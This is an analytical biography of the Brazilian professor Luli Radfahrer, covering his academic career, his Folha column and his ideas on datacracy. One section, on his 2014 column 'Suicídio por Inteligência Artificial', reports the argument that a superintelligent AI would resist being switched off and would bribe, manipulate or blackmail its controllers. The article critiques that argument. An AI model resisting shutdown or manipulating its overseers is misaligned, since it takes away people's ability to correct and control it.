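# Luli Radfahrer: professor of digital communication at the University of São Paulo and former Folha columnist

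## Training, internet work, books and university career

Luli Radfahrer is the professional name of Luiz Guilherme de Carvalho Antunes, a Brazilian professor of digital communication at the School of Communications and Arts of the University of São Paulo (ECA-USP). He has worked with the internet since 1994, in advertising and as a consultant, and has written books on web design and on cloud services. He also wrote more than 300 columns on digital technology for Folha de S.Paulo, a Brazilian daily newspaper.

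Radfahrer was a Folha columnist for six and a half years. He said goodbye to his readers on 19 April 2016 in *Olá, preciso ir* ("Hello, I must be going"), and by November the newspaper was describing him on its site as an "ex-colunista" (former columnist).

His career is recorded under two names, so the records could be mistaken for those of two people. USP's library catalogue lists him as an ECA author under Antunes, but cites his books under "Radfahrer, Luli". Radfahrer is German for "cyclist". The state research foundation, FAPESP, uses his legal name and mentions the other name in the first line of its entry.

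### Degrees and agency work

The fullest account of his education is FAPESP's English-language profile, *Luiz Guilherme de Carvalho Antunes*. Its text comes from his entry in Lattes, the national database where Brazilian researchers post their own curricula, so it is self-reported.

Radfahrer earned a degree in computer technology in 1986 from Mackenzie, a private university in São Paulo, and a second undergraduate degree, in advertising, from USP in 1991. He started working with the internet in 1994, then completed a master's (1998) and a doctorate (2002) in communication sciences, both at USP.

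The main source for Radfahrer's commercial career is a short author's note that Folha ran under his columns, such as *Vinte e tantos* (2014). According to the note, he had been a director at some of the largest advertising agencies in Brazil, and by 2014 he was a digital innovation consultant with clients in Brazil, the United States, Europe and the Middle East. The note doesn't name any agencies, clients or projects or date the directorships, and the FAPESP profile omits the agencies altogether. This is little evidence for judging his advertising work, but it does show that he advised clients while holding a university post. The consulting is probably related to the kind of book he wrote in 2012.

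### The books

Market Press published his 265-page book *Design/Web/design 2* in 2001, between his master's and his doctorate. The number in the title implies an earlier volume. USP's cataloguers filed the book under graphic design, the World Wide Web, computer graphics and drawing, but not programming or marketing, which suggests that it covers how web pages look and was written for web designers.

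Elsevier published Radfahrer's *Enciclopédia da Nuvem* ("Encyclopedia of the Cloud") in 2012, eleven years after his book on making web pages. In it he compiled and analysed about 550 cloud services, which are programs and storage that run on a provider's machines and that customers reach over the internet. (The newspaper note gives the figure as 550, the FAPESP profile as "more than 550".) The note describes them as tools and services for companies, so the book's natural readers were firms deciding which services they needed, a different readership from that of the earlier book.

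He also wrote shorter pieces for magazines. *Qual é a agenda do digital?* ("What is the digital agenda?"), listed in USP's catalogue, is a one-page piece published in *Imprensa* in 2011. At the time of his 2014 columns, he also kept a blog on technology trends.

### Teaching at ECA-USP

Radfahrer started teaching at ECA-USP in about 1995. This estimate is based on two author's notes in which he is listed as having 19 years at the school, one dated 12 May 2014 and the other under his *O que há de errado com eles?*, which appeared on 3 November 2014. If both counts are exact, he started between November 1994 and May 1995, but newspapers do not always update such notes, so the date could easily be a year off. In his farewell column, he recalled that he was still very young when he took on the classes.

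By 2014 he could have been a *professor-doutor*, USP's rank for teachers with a doctorate, for at most twelve years, because his doctorate dates from 2002. Read literally, the notes give him that rank for all 19 years, but the figure must cover all his teaching at the school, which began about three years before his master's and seven before his doctorate.

The FAPESP profile lists several topics within his field, digital communication. Some continue the work of the design books, including digital interface design, human-computer interaction, and "natural" interfaces, which people operate by means such as speech or gesture. He links natural interfaces to bringing more people online. Other topics are closer to what newspaper readers knew him for, such as the effects of digital communication on society and the dynamics of online communities. The profile also lists education and remote learning.

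### Livre-docência and the rank of associate professor

At USP, a *professor-doutor* rises to the next rank, associate professor, by earning the *livre-docência*, a Brazilian qualification above the doctorate that requires a thesis and examination. English has no settled term for it. Eneus Trindade (2018), another ECA-USP professor, translates it in a French curriculum vitae as *habilitation à diriger des recherches*, the French qualification for directing research.

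The school runs the examination as a public competition "of credentials and examinations" (*de títulos e provas*), although successful candidates receive a title rather than a post. *Edital 01-2024-ECA* (ECA-USP, 2024) gave candidates two weeks in March 2024 to register. A board then examines them, which took two days in December 2021 for a candidate in film, radio and television (ECA-USP, 2021). That board had five professors: two from the school, one from USP's economics and business faculty, and two from the Universidade Federal Fluminense, a federal university in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Each gave a separate mark, and the school's governing council approved the board's report the following week.

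The title of *livre-docente* and the rank of associate professor are close to interchangeable in practice. In one recruitment notice, ECA-USP accepts either a *livre-docente* diploma or the rector's order making the candidate an associate professor as proof of the same requirement. The title is also not rare. ECA-USP's *Projeto Acadêmico do Departamento de Relações Públicas, Propaganda e Turismo* (2023) describes it as an important stage in a teaching career and lists only six professors without it in a department of 25.

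Radfahrer completed his *livre-docência* and defended the thesis in 2015, according to his farewell column, which does not mention a postdoc. His English profile instead lists a "postdoc" at USP that year and says he "recently defended his postdoctorate" under the title "Datacracy", his word for what social networks and smart cities do to political and social regimes.

The "postdoc" and the *livre-docência* are almost certainly the same thing, and "postdoc" looks like a loose translation. A postdoc is a period of research after the doctorate and does not normally end in a thesis defence, whereas a *livre-docência* does. Brazilian academics also list the two separately, as Trindade does with a postdoctoral stay in Portugal in 2008–09 and a *livre-docência* at USP in 2012. Radfahrer was a *professor-doutor* in the notes of 2014 and is an associate professor in the FAPESP profile, a promotion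 that a postdoc would not have brought him.

Thirteen years passed between his doctorate and this second thesis, and he wrote the newspaper column for about half of that time. Brazilian universities are responsible for teaching, research and public outreach (*extensão*), and in his farewell column he wrote that he had chosen to sacrifice research for a while in favour of outreach. After finishing the thesis, he gave up the column to make room for new research. He wrote that he had watched respected intellectuals give in to the temptations of the market, and that he thought it selfish to abandon research in a country that needed it so much.

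The FAPESP profile, on a page whose data was updated on 2 August 2025, describes him as a tenured associate professor at ECA-USP. The wording is probably older than that update, since it still presents a 2015 defence as recent.

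## The Folha column, 2009 to 2016

Radfahrer wrote a weekly column about innovation and the influence of digital technology on social life, which he later gave up for research. He had no experience of newspaper work when Sérgio Dávila, a Folha journalist, invited him to write it. Some people told him the column would be a great shop window (*vitrina*), but he thought of it as a great pane of glass (*vidraça*) that would attract stones.

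### Dates and schedule

His farewell gives no date for the first column, but counting back six and a half years from 19 April 2016 gives October 2009. He wrote that he never even thought of taking a holiday, and a weekly column from that October would total about 340, consistent with his "more than 300". When IHU On-Line (2009), the magazine of a Jesuit university institute in southern Brazil, interviewed him in August 2009, it introduced him by his degrees, his post at USP and a book called *O Fim da Idade Mídia* (a pun on *Idade Média*, the Middle Ages), and not as a columnist. This is weak evidence that he had not yet started, because short introductions leave things out. The earliest column found with a firm date is *Ciclos e pulsações* (2011) ("Cycles and pulsations"), from 20 April 2011, so a start in late 2009 is likely but unconfirmed.

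In 2011 the column ran in the print edition of Tec, Folha's technology section, at first on Wednesdays and from late November on Mondays. It was still in print on 24 February 2014, when *Carros e brinquedos* ("Cars and toys") appeared on page F6. By 12 May, according to the note beneath it, the column was on the Tec website, so it had probably left the printed newspaper in between. By April 2015 it had moved to Tuesdays. The later columns could also be much longer, perhaps because the web gave Radfahrer more room. One from April 2016 is about twice as long as one from November 2011.

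### Method

Radfahrer wanted each column to be a small, almost academic study in the form of an opinion piece. He meant the text to be closer to research than to a ready-made opinion about everything, which he called Facebook's territory. He said he read more than ten sources for each column, about 150 pages in all. That comes to some 45,000 pages across 300 columns, which is a lot for someone who was also teaching and consulting, and his word is the only evidence for it. He admitted that he took a while to find the format and thanked his first editor, Leonardo Cruz, for his patience, so the description probably fits the later columns better than the first ones.

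He called the result a kind of method for popularising science. He wrote that a newspaper text is more ephemeral than an academic publication but that its reach is beyond comparison, and he gave this as his reason for putting outreach ahead of research for some years.

But readers couldn't see the research. Folha's printable version of a column lists its links at the end, and the long list for his farewell links only to his own columns. The printable versions of three other 2016 columns, on speed, Facebook and online piecework, list no links. Those three columns don't cite any study by title either, although one is full of figures. Popular science should give readers a way to check its figures, though it doesn't need footnotes.

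He was also free to choose the form of his columns, and he used that freedom to write manifestos. *Vinte e tantos* ("Twenty-something"), from May 2014, is a monologue in which Radfahrer speaks as a person in their twenties answering an older "you". The speaker says that both generations' portraits of the young, the creative entrepreneur and the lazy brat, are caricatures. The speaker accepts some charges, such as always being on the phone, but turns others back on the accuser, asking why someone who uses botox should mind a tattoo. The speaker asks Google how to boil an egg because the older person is never available. The piece is lively, but it makes one person from a comfortable city family, who has "everything", stand for a whole generation, and many Brazilians in their twenties would not have recognised themselves.

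### From networks to companies

USP's cataloguers filed several of the earlier columns under practical headings. *99% de transpiração* (2011) ("99% perspiration") is under website planning, *Sólido como o ar* (2011) ("Solid as air") is under mobile telephones and multinational companies, and *Vem brincar comigo* (2013) ("Come and play with me") is under games. These are subjects a consultant would write about, and they are close to the subject of his 2012 guide to cloud services.

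Still, he was already writing about power in 2011. On 2 November, about six weeks after the Occupy Wall Street protests began in New York, Radfahrer (2011) wrote that it was naive to expect marchers with iPhones to defeat the excesses of Wall Street and China. He attributed those excesses to a network that had been consolidating since the early twentieth century. He argued that networks, such as the internet and road traffic, have no identifiable centre and absorb most shocks by spreading them across all their parts. He explained Japan's recovery from stagnation, earthquakes and tsunamis this way. Occasionally, he wrote, a trivial disturbance sets off a chain reaction instead, especially when the network is saturated, as in a blackout. He concluded that people who want to challenge a network must understand it, as a hacker would, and then patiently build its replacement, which he said was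 how slavery and feudalism ended.

This theory fits any outcome. If the protests fizzled out, the network had absorbed them, and if they had brought down a bank, they would have been the small disturbance that starts a cascade. Calling Japan's recovery predictable after the fact has the same fault. Slavery is also a poor example of what patience achieves, since revolts, laws and, in the United States, a civil war helped end it.

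Radfahrer did not attribute power to anyone in particular in that column or in one from May 2011, in which he compared technology to small, fragile organisms that support and live off one another (Radfahrer, 2011). Over the next few years, he began to name companies.

*Feudalismo Digital* (11 November 2013) may belong to this change. Its catalogue headings include social networks, digital communication and information technology, which indicate its subject but not its argument. Others also used the feudal metaphor. Silveira, a Brazilian scholar of digital networks, used "informational feudalism" in *Cibercultura, commons e feudalismo informacional*, and *The Neofeudalising Tendency of Communicative Capitalism* traces "digital feudalism" to a Harvard Business Review article by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier listed abuses by Facebook, Google, Apple and other companies and concluded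 that power was shifting to them. In the usual version of the metaphor, users are like tenants who live on a lord's land on the lord's terms. The comparison is imperfect because the law tied serfs to the land, whereas users can close their accounts, even if they lose their contacts by leaving.

*Pornografia on-line não é pornografia* (2013) ("Online pornography is not pornography") followed a week later, and this time the cataloguers added "social aspects" to four of the five headings. By 2014 Radfahrer was criticizing Facebook directly, likening it to North Korea, a closed regime whose population becomes disconnected and unable to oppose it. The comparison is badly strained, since Facebook users, unlike North Koreans, are free to leave. He also predicted that drones would soon carry the internet to places without it and spread the illusion that the internet and Facebook are the same thing.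 Facebook stopped building its own drones in 2018.

### Efficiency and speed

In *Ferramentas, tecnocracia e tecnopólio* (2015), Radfahrer mostly retells *Technopoly*, a book by the American cultural critic Neil Postman, who sorted societies into three kinds by their relation to technology. In a tool-using culture, people make tools for particular purposes, such as ploughing, painting or burning incense at mass, and their customs decide how they use them. In a technocracy, tools and processes become central to how people see the world and compete with older values. Efficiency becomes the main value, and people come to believe they should do whatever is possible. In a technopoly, efficiency has displaced the older values, and nobody needs to ban the old customs because people no longer notice them. They trust a machine's measurements over human judgement and treat anything they cannot measure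 as worthless or unreal.

The column is most useful on information. Radfahrer, following Postman, dates the idea of information without context to the telegraph rather than the internet. From the mid-nineteenth century, people could quickly receive large amounts of news that was addressed to nobody in particular and had no bearing on anything they had to do. A technopoly then treats more information as the cure for the world's problems, although a lack of information rarely explains hunger or war.

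Radfahrer's history is too simple. He writes that before industry, people regarded poverty as a misfortune for which everyone was responsible, and that they could not imagine tools creating differences between people. That is hard to believe of societies with castes, which he mentions himself, or with armoured knights. He also never applies the scheme, even to say whether Brazil in 2015 was a technopoly or what would count as evidence that it was. Commenting on the present was his job as a columnist, but he ends by regretting that Postman, who died in 2003, cannot do it.

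*Sofremos de dependência por velocidade* (2016), published nine months later, develops a remark from that column, that technocracy turned time into an enemy to beat. Radfahrer argues that people depend on speed and should stop treating it as good in itself. He writes that automation was supposed to bring a "revolution of leisure", but people send e-mails to check that other e-mails have arrived, and drive furiously to the beach to rest sooner. He traces the taste for speed to modernist art, above all to the Futurists of the early twentieth century, who admired machines, youth and big cities. In his account, though, the main cause is that laptops and phones made the boss reachable all day, which led employees to police themselves more strictly than any boss in an office had done.

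He is scornful of digital detoxes and weekends offline because tasks keep piling up in the meantime. That is a good objection, but it applies equally to his own remedy. He asks readers to re-examine their dependence on speed and writes that new ideas now matter more than new technologies, but an employee who has stopped valuing speed still has to reply if an employer expects an answer at ten in the evening. There is also a tension in his diagnosis. He writes that innovation seems to have accelerated daily life, and then that the world was always this fast and complex and people merely lacked the devices to see it. These explanations would call for different responses, because only the first involves a change in how people live rather than in what they notice.

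### Polarisation on Facebook

Radfahrer's column *Hatebook* appeared on 22 March 2016, during the fight over impeaching President Dilma Rousseff, which he does not mention. He writes that intolerance had grown in recent months, mainly on social networks, and that Facebook had created an invisible ideological dictatorship.

Radfahrer argues that Facebook and Google depend on advertising, so they have to keep people on their services. To do that, they study each user's preferences and filter the internet into something as pleasant and free of conflict as a living room. The longer people use the service, the less they come across views unlike their own. Human psychology makes this worse, he adds, because people look for and remember whatever confirms their beliefs, and would interpret even neutral information with a bias. An approving community also shouts down objections, and people without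 firm views go along because it is easier, much as managers used to buy IBM because nobody got fired for it.

Each of these steps is plausible, but the later ones weaken the first. If people seek confirmation and give in to groups anyway, they might well have split into camps on a network that showed them everything. Radfahrer even says that the psychologist Gustave Le Bon's account of crowd behaviour, from the end of the nineteenth century, is still correct. It is therefore hard to say how much of the hatred Facebook's filter caused, and he offers no way of finding out. He also claims that the big news media distort mostly by leaving things out, whereas distortion on social networks is openly intentional. He gives no evidence for this claim, which favours newspapers like the one he was writing for.

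### Microwork

The most concrete of these columns, *Os escravos contemporâneos criados pela tecnologia* (2016), appeared a week before the farewell. It is about Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon opened in 2005, where companies pay people for tiny online tasks. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a man hidden inside. Radfahrer argues that much of the internet works the same way. When a search brings up a shop's telephone number and opening hours, the user credits the machine, but a worker may well have visited the shop's site and put the details in order.

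He writes that Amazon's service had more than 100,000 workers. A task took about five minutes at most and paid between one cent and five dollars. Even a dedicated worker rarely made more than two dollars an hour, and those without an American bank account were paid in gift vouchers. Clients could reject finished work without much explanation and keep their money. He puts the whole market at almost $500 million a year, about a thousandth of what companies spent on ordinary outsourcing to poor countries.

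His explanation of why the workers put up with this is the strongest part. Companies cut jobs into anonymous pieces, so workers can seldom tell who the client is. They also can't see how many others are in the same position. Workers on an old assembly line could at least talk to each other, but here everyone sits alone at a computer, afraid of losing a small income, and nobody protests.

However, "slaves" is the wrong word for these workers. By his own account, anyone with an e-mail address could sign up, and nothing he describes would stop them from leaving. He describes badly paid piecework without legal protection, which is bad enough. He concedes that the pay after costs was roughly the minimum wage, though he objects that the workers had no formal registration or benefits. The chess machine doesn't justify the word either, since he describes the man inside as a talented player, not a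 slave.

He also expected computers to need about three more decades to outdo people at tasks such as transcribing audio, reading handwriting and recognising objects in photographs. Only ten years later, AI does all three routinely.

### Strong diagnoses, mild remedies

Slavery is the image Radfahrer used most often. In *Democracia, controle e escravidão* ("Democracy, control and slavery"), from March 2015, Radfahrer (2015) called the endless consumption of personalised experiences a form of slavery, and compared shiny devices to the little mirrors and glass beads of colonial trade. His column on Postman ends with the "mechanical slaves" that were supposed to serve people. He applied the word to both an Amazon worker earning two dollars an hour and someone who likes a new phone, so readers can no longer judge from it how serious a problem is.

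He was more consistent about technology itself, which he thought people had made and could question. In *Tecnofilia*, from June 2014, he wrote that technology is not part of the natural order of things and recommended a "digital ambivalence". In *O triste fim do sonho hippie* ("The sad end of the hippie dream"), from May 2015, Radfahrer (2015) attacked a mixture of hippie anarchism, free-market economics and the belief that technology decides how society develops. He thought this mixture would bring more unhappiness and segregation instead of freedom.

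By comparison, he asked little of readers. In *Uma nova divisão de classes* (2014), Radfahrer warned that people without internet access would struggle even to apply for a job, and told those with access to learn to take the new tools apart instead of consuming them passively. *Hatebook* ends with advice to seek out different opinions and do one's homework before taking a position. In *Frankenstein e o admirável mundo novo* ("Frankenstein and the brave new world"), Radfahrer (2015) saw hope only in a deep awareness of how the interface works and what it does to people. He went furthest in December 2014, when he urged readers to drop their "blind devotion" and demand better behaviour from rich technology companies.

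Radfahrer wrote as a teacher, and his solution was usually that people should learn more. This does not match his diagnosis. If Facebook filters the news because of advertising income, careful readers will not change that income. If microworkers cannot find one another, a union, a labour court or a law on platforms might help them, but he proposed none of these in his column on microwork. He didn't ask for legislation in the columns on Postman, speed and Facebook either.

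His focus therefore shifted only partly from tools to power. He already had doubts about the powerful in 2011, but he thought protesters were naive and the system was almost too diffuse to blame. By 2016 he was naming Amazon and Facebook, and he sympathized with the people at the bottom.

### Readers and the farewell

There is no known published reply to the columns from a reader or a scholar, so the weak points in Radfahrer's reasoning seem to have gone unchallenged in print. He found the response gratifying, both online and in the corridors of the university, but quoted none of it. The institute behind IHU On-Line reprinted at least two of the columns in 2011, which shows some interest in them but does not test their arguments.

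He took the title of his last column, "Hello, I must be going", from a song in the film *Animal Crackers* (1930), in which Groucho Marx arrives at a party as guest of honour and announces that he has to leave. Over the previous year he had used the column to test readers' reactions to some of the ideas in his *livre-docência* thesis, including datacracy. He considered writing every two weeks instead of giving up the column, but decided that this would not free enough time for research. By his account, he and Folha settled on a "separation of convenience", like a couple who are fond of each other but have to live in different places. Folha's account is not known.

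To show the range of his subjects, he linked to fifteen old columns, on topics from war to reading habits. Of the fourteen with a date, none is from before 2013 and nine are from his last twelve months. He may just have remembered the recent ones best, but the choice also suggests he wanted to be remembered more for his columns on work, hatred and speed than for those on websites.

He planned to take a break from social media and then revive his blog with some of the columns and some new texts. He wrote that he and Folha might get back together one day, but no later column by him in the newspaper is known.

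## What his columns said about artificial intelligence

In his farewell, Radfahrer linked the words "artificial intelligence" to one old column, *Suicídio por Inteligência Artificial* ("Suicide by artificial intelligence"). It appeared on Folha's website on 23 June 2014, a few weeks before *Superintelligence*, the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that brought the same fear to a wide public. Radfahrer's other columns on the subject are calmer, and some contradict this one.

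### The perfect psychopath

Radfahrer opens with a fantasy in which humanity has decided that it is a failed species and ought to die out. It is too cowardly to kill itself, so it builds "the perfect psychopath" to do the job. He writes that this may sound like bad science fiction but could be the very near future.

Radfahrer's argument starts with the Singularity, the moment when believers hope people and machines will merge into a single superintelligence. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor best known for the idea, expected it in 2045, according to IHU (2012), the site of the Jesuit institute that reprinted some of Radfahrer's columns. Radfahrer attributes the hope to "geeks, nerds and technophiles" without naming anyone. He finds it mystical because, despite its scientific appearance, it promises abundance, youth and eternal life.

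He accepts most of their technical claims, though, and draws a darker conclusion from them. Machines already do hundreds of jobs well in areas such as finance, hospitals and transport, and removing them now would cause a crisis. He expects them to make most of the decisions that govern people's lives soon. He thinks they could also match human intelligence, because engineers don't need to take the brain apart to build an intelligent machine, just as they didn't need to copy a bird to build a flying one. After that, no biological limit would stop the machines from improving themselves repeatedly, producing new versions every minute.

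A self-aware machine, he continues, would not let anyone switch it off, because that would get in the way of the goals people had programmed into it. It would do anything to reach those goals, even if its heat fried the biosphere, and would bribe, manipulate or blackmail its controllers without remorse. It might be thousands of times more intelligent than they are.

The point about the off switch is good, and it doesn't depend on self-awareness. A machine can't finish any job while it is off, so a machine that plans well enough has a reason to stay on. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had published this argument in 2008. Radfahrer doesn't mention Omohundro or any other author, book or study.

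Radfahrer attributes his dates to "specialists", who put the chance of an AI comparable to a human at more than 10% within 15 years and more than 50% by the middle of the century. The figures probably come, directly or through a book, from a small survey that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg ran at an Oxford conference in 2011, where the median answers were 2028 and 2050. People who attend a conference on machine intelligence are likely to expect human-level AI sooner than other computer scientists do.

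He also lists thirteen little-known "companies" in the race, alongside Google, Facebook and Amazon. This overstates the number of competitors, because several of the thirteen are not companies. SOAR and LIDA are academic models of how a mind might work, and AIXItl is a mathematical construction far too slow to run in practice. He counts the firm Cycorp and its project Cyc as two separate companies.

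The fifteen years end in 2029. In 2014, it was unlikely that a machine comparable to a human would exist by then. It is no longer unlikely, although people still disagree about what would count as such a machine.

### Aims, makers and users

The suicide is there for effect, since nobody in Radfahrer's argument wants humanity to die. People gradually hand over control, which he expects to be painless and even fun, and the machine harms them because they are in its way. He had used a similar opening three weeks earlier in *Papo de máquina* (2014) ("Machine talk"), which begins with a conspiracy among the new machines. The conspiracy turns out to be small sensors sending temperatures, locations and stock levels to a server.

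The comparison to a psychopath is also mostly for effect. Radfahrer calls the machine both paranoid and fearless, two traits that hardly fit together. He also writes that machines are amoral, and his argument requires only that the machine be indifferent to everything outside its task. He found a better comparison a year later in *Ferramentas, tecnocracia e tecnopólio*, where he warns against trusting social, moral or political matters to a bureaucrat, human or technological, who is indifferent to anything outside a speciality. The bureaucrat is a duller image than the earlier column's "mechanical Genghis Khan" but a more accurate one, because Genghis Khan wanted to conquer people and Radfahrer's argument is about indifference.

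So the danger in the column comes from the machine's aims, although people put them there. Radfahrer accuses the makers of carelessness, not malice. He writes that loyalty is very hard to program and that none of the developers seems worried about it, and he offers the volume of military investment as proof. That investment proves little, because an army needs weapons that obey. The accusation was also unfair to at least one developer, Omohundro, who had published the warning about off switches. His company, Self-Aware Systems, is probably the "Self-Aware" on Radfahrer's list.

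The column mentions users only near the end, when Radfahrer compares humanity to colonised Indians and asks what people will have to give up for the prosperity the invaders promise. It doesn't describe anyone using AI to cheat, spy on or exploit others, which is surprising because he attacked Facebook in the same year. He comes closest to social criticism when he remarks that a society obsessed with competition would find such a machine the perfect leader.

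That remark connects the column to *Tecnofilia* (2014), published a week earlier, in which he described a "statistical imperative" that overrides nature, biology and the emotions without taking responsibility for the harm to people. The psychopath seems to personify this imperative. If so, Radfahrer was writing as much about a culture of efficiency as about software, which would explain why he says so little about how actual programs work.

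In a single sentence, he says people must impose ethics and morality on machines while they still can. He doesn't say who should do it, whose ethics they should use or how anyone would check the result. His December 2014 demand for better behavior was addressed to technology companies. His own argument also makes the remedy sound hopeless, because if loyalty is very hard to program, ethics is probably harder, and he says it is impossible to know what such machines would think.

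### Mechanical slaves

Robots had appeared in the titles of Radfahrer's columns since *Eu vs. robô* ("Me vs. robot"), which Folha printed on page F6 of Tec on 3 December 2012. USP's cataloguers filed it under headings such as the internet, websites and software tools, but not under robotics or artificial intelligence. The robot was therefore probably a program that does things on the web, and the column may have had little to do with artificial intelligence.

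*Escravos mecânicos* (2014) ("Mechanical slaves") is a more likely forerunner of the June column. It appeared in Folha on 3 March 2014, and its catalogue headings are operating systems, androids and technology. He may have been writing about *Her*, Spike Jonze's film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, which would explain the unusual pairing of the first two headings. He did write about the film three weeks later, in *Sobre "Roritas" e mulheres-objeto* (2014) ("On 'Roritas' and women as objects").

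In that column, Radfahrer notes that people had talked a lot about whether someone could love a piece of technology, but very little about what it means to own a conscious being. He writes that the conversations between the hero, Theodore, and the system, Samantha, would make audiences uncomfortable if they took place in the film *12 Years a Slave*.

He places Samantha in a long line of helpful, usually female machines. One of the first was Eliza, a language program from the 1960s named after the flower seller in Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*, whom a professor trains to pass for a duchess. Another is *LovePlus+*, a Japanese game in which the player courts one of three schoolgirls. The girls adapt to the player's wishes but quarrel if they feel neglected. The game never ends, so they wait until the player gives up on them. He concludes that Samantha is a perfect wife whom her owner can dismiss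 with a click, and who leaves without rebelling when she has had enough. He does not find this vision of the future inspiring.

In a March column he objected to machines that are comfortable in submission, but in June he complained that nobody was working on making them loyal or servile. Both worries are reasonable, but they conflict if the machine is conscious, as he supposes in both columns, because a conscious machine built to obey would be the kind of slave he objected to in March. He could have avoided the conflict by asking for machines that care about people rather than serve them. His call for ethics in June may have meant that, but he doesn't draw the distinction.

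### Second thoughts

Two months after the June column, Radfahrer returned to the Singularity in *Deus ex-machina* (2014) and treated it as a religion. He argues that people evolved to look for an agent behind every event, because footprints can lead to prey or to a predator. He also argues that they evolved to dwell on the bad, which makes them long for an escape. Believers in the Singularity expect to upload their minds to machines and live happily ever after, and he thinks this comforting dream distracts them from inequality, pollution and global warming.

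The same explanation applies equally to his psychopathic machine. If people are prone to see agents everywhere and to dwell on threats, they will be prone to imagine a malevolent machine, and that belief is as religious as belief in a machine heaven. He comes close to admitting this when he traces the Western fear of robots to myths such as the Golem, the creature of Jewish folklore that might turn on its maker. He says that attitudes are healthier in Japan, where a robot rebellion would be more of a headache than a tragedy. Explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false, so this explanation does not refute the argument about the off switch, though he never said whether he still believed that argument.

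In *Frankenstein e o Admirável Mundo Novo* (April 2015), Radfahrer objects to the kind of story he had told earlier. He complains that most readings of *Frankenstein* link technology, autonomy and monstrosity in a simple and dogmatic way. He is more interested in the scientist, whom he finds selfish, blind to the suffering he may cause and rather like the admired entrepreneurs of Silicon Valley. He adds that the scientists who built the atomic bomb avoided criticism by presenting themselves as mere technicians. He now puts most of the blame on the makers, whereas in June 2014 he had portrayed them as merely careless.

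Radfahrer also became much less impressed by the machines. In 2014 he had written that a machine equal to humans was "practically tomorrow", but in his 2016 column on microwork he did not expect computers to outdo people at recognising objects in photographs until the mid-2040s. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since small children can recognise objects in photographs. The 2016 forecast turned out to be the less accurate of the two. He also reported that some Asian "virtual girlfriend" apps had replaced their chat programs with human workers who pretended to be the programs.

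### Whether a mind is a machine

USP's catalogue also lists a piece called *Encarar a mente como máquina é mais um dogma do que ciência* ("Seeing the mind as a machine is more dogma than science"). Its date and outlet are unknown, so it could be earlier or later than the June column. Someone who held the view in its title might well find the idea of a superintelligent machine silly.

Radfahrer came close to that in May 2011, when he wrote that the great mistake of the last century's information scientists was to believe that technology could synthesise intelligence, when it really imitates life. He expected millions of devices whose behaviour would look organic, rather than one efficient, planned system. But in the June column he wrote that cognitive science had made it clear that the human mind carries out physical processes, and that recreating it would be extremely complex but not impossible.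 Taken literally, this is very close to the view that the undated title calls a dogma.

The two can still be reconciled. The American philosopher John Searle argued that a mind can be physical without being a computer program. In his view, a program that simulates a mind doesn't understand anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. A machine can also be dangerous without having a mind, if it is good at choosing actions that achieve its goal. Radfahrer's example of flight supports this, since an aeroplane is nothing like a bird inside and still outflies one. On this reading, it is dogma to say that people think the way computers compute, but there is still a danger that computers will outdo people.

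Two of his later columns fit this reading well. In *O mito da neutralidade tecnológica* (2014), he recalls the computing pioneer Alan Turing's suggestion that a machine could pass for a person by imitating people's reactions, without reproducing human intelligence. Even if superintelligence is slow to arrive, Radfahrer writes, machines could become some of the best actors on the planet. Many people would then treat them as living beings, and anyone who criticised them would find it harder to be heard. This forecast was shrewder than that of the psychopath, and chatbots have since made the first part of it ordinary.

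In *Computa, computador* (2015), he writes that computers cannot "(yet)" reason on their own but are already far more than tools. He argues that engineers could take an old computer apart and follow what it did, but a household machine now performs billions of operations a second, too many and too entangled for anyone to pick out one by one.

On this reading, Radfahrer would have to drop the self-awareness and selfishness he gave his psychopath, as well as the sentence about recreating the mind. His 2011 claim would hold only if by "intelligence" he meant understanding rather than performance. He could keep most of his argument that AI is dangerous, because a machine can resist being switched off without having any inner life. He doesn't state this position in any of these columns, and his use of "yet" in 2015 suggests that he had not settled on it.

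Turing expected people to stop arguing about such things by the end of the twentieth century, but they still do. In April 2026, Folha published an essay by the Brazilian historian of mathematics Tatiana Roque (2026), *'Hype da IA' não pode rebaixar o pensamento humano* ("AI hype must not degrade human thought"), in which she discusses that prediction and warns that a lack of humility about what people know could lead to catastrophe.

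## Datacracy, from newspaper column to thesis and radio

In his last year at Folha, Radfahrer was working on an idea he called "datacracy" (*datacracia*), or government by data. He used the word for a column, his *livre-docência* thesis, a research group and a radio column. Between 2015 and 2020 he reused much of the same wording, but he first saw datacracy as a hope, then as a threat, and then as something in between.

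### The hopeful version

*Datacracia*, which Radfahrer published on 7 April 2015, begins with surveillance. Calls, payments, GPS and social networks leave traces that together show with growing precision how people move around a city. He writes that private life as people know it is over, and that complaining about this is as useless as complaining about television sets.

He then asks what governments could do with the traces. He argues that Western institutions date from a slower, less informed age. Parties and unions treat their members as a uniform mass, and both Adam Smith's markets and Marx's classes are impersonal. In practice, people form shifting "tribes" whose members go to the same kinds of places, dress alike and have similar spending habits, whatever their job or neighbourhood. Algorithms could detect these groups and help develop a "datacracy", which would prevent shortages,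 guide investment and simulate public measures. Eventually, water, food, waste, transport, education and energy would become self-regulating systems driven by public needs and preferences.

He does not define the term more precisely than that. In this scheme, city governments hold the power and residents supply the data, often without knowing it. He admits that mayors could lose much of their role, but believes that "well-intentioned" administrations should use the algorithms as technical consultants. He adds that advertisers, phone companies, banks and supermarkets already exploit such data, so society should now benefit from it too.

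The weakest step in this argument is the one from prediction to preference. Radfahrer says that one can, in a way, observe people as one observes ants or bees, because they very rarely depart from their routines. He attributes this claim to unnamed "social experiments". He probably meant the work of the MIT researcher Alex Pentland, whom he cites beside a very similar passage in 2020. In one well-known study, Pentland and Nathan Eagle tracked about a hundred people at MIT through their phones, but students and staff with timetables are easier to predict than most people.

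Even a perfectly regular routine doesn't show what people would choose. Someone who spends two hours on a bus every morning is very predictable, but may want a job closer to home. A system that treats the journey as a preference will provide more buses. Parties and unions are crude, but they give the passenger a way to say they want something else.

Unlike most of Radfahrer's columns, this one ends by calling for a strong legal and institutional system to decide what kind of datacracy it will be, while protecting individual freedoms and encouraging transparency. But he has just described the existing institutions as nearly exhausted, and he doesn't name any right, court or statute that would achieve this. Brazil had no general data protection law at the time, and its Congress didn't pass one until 2018.

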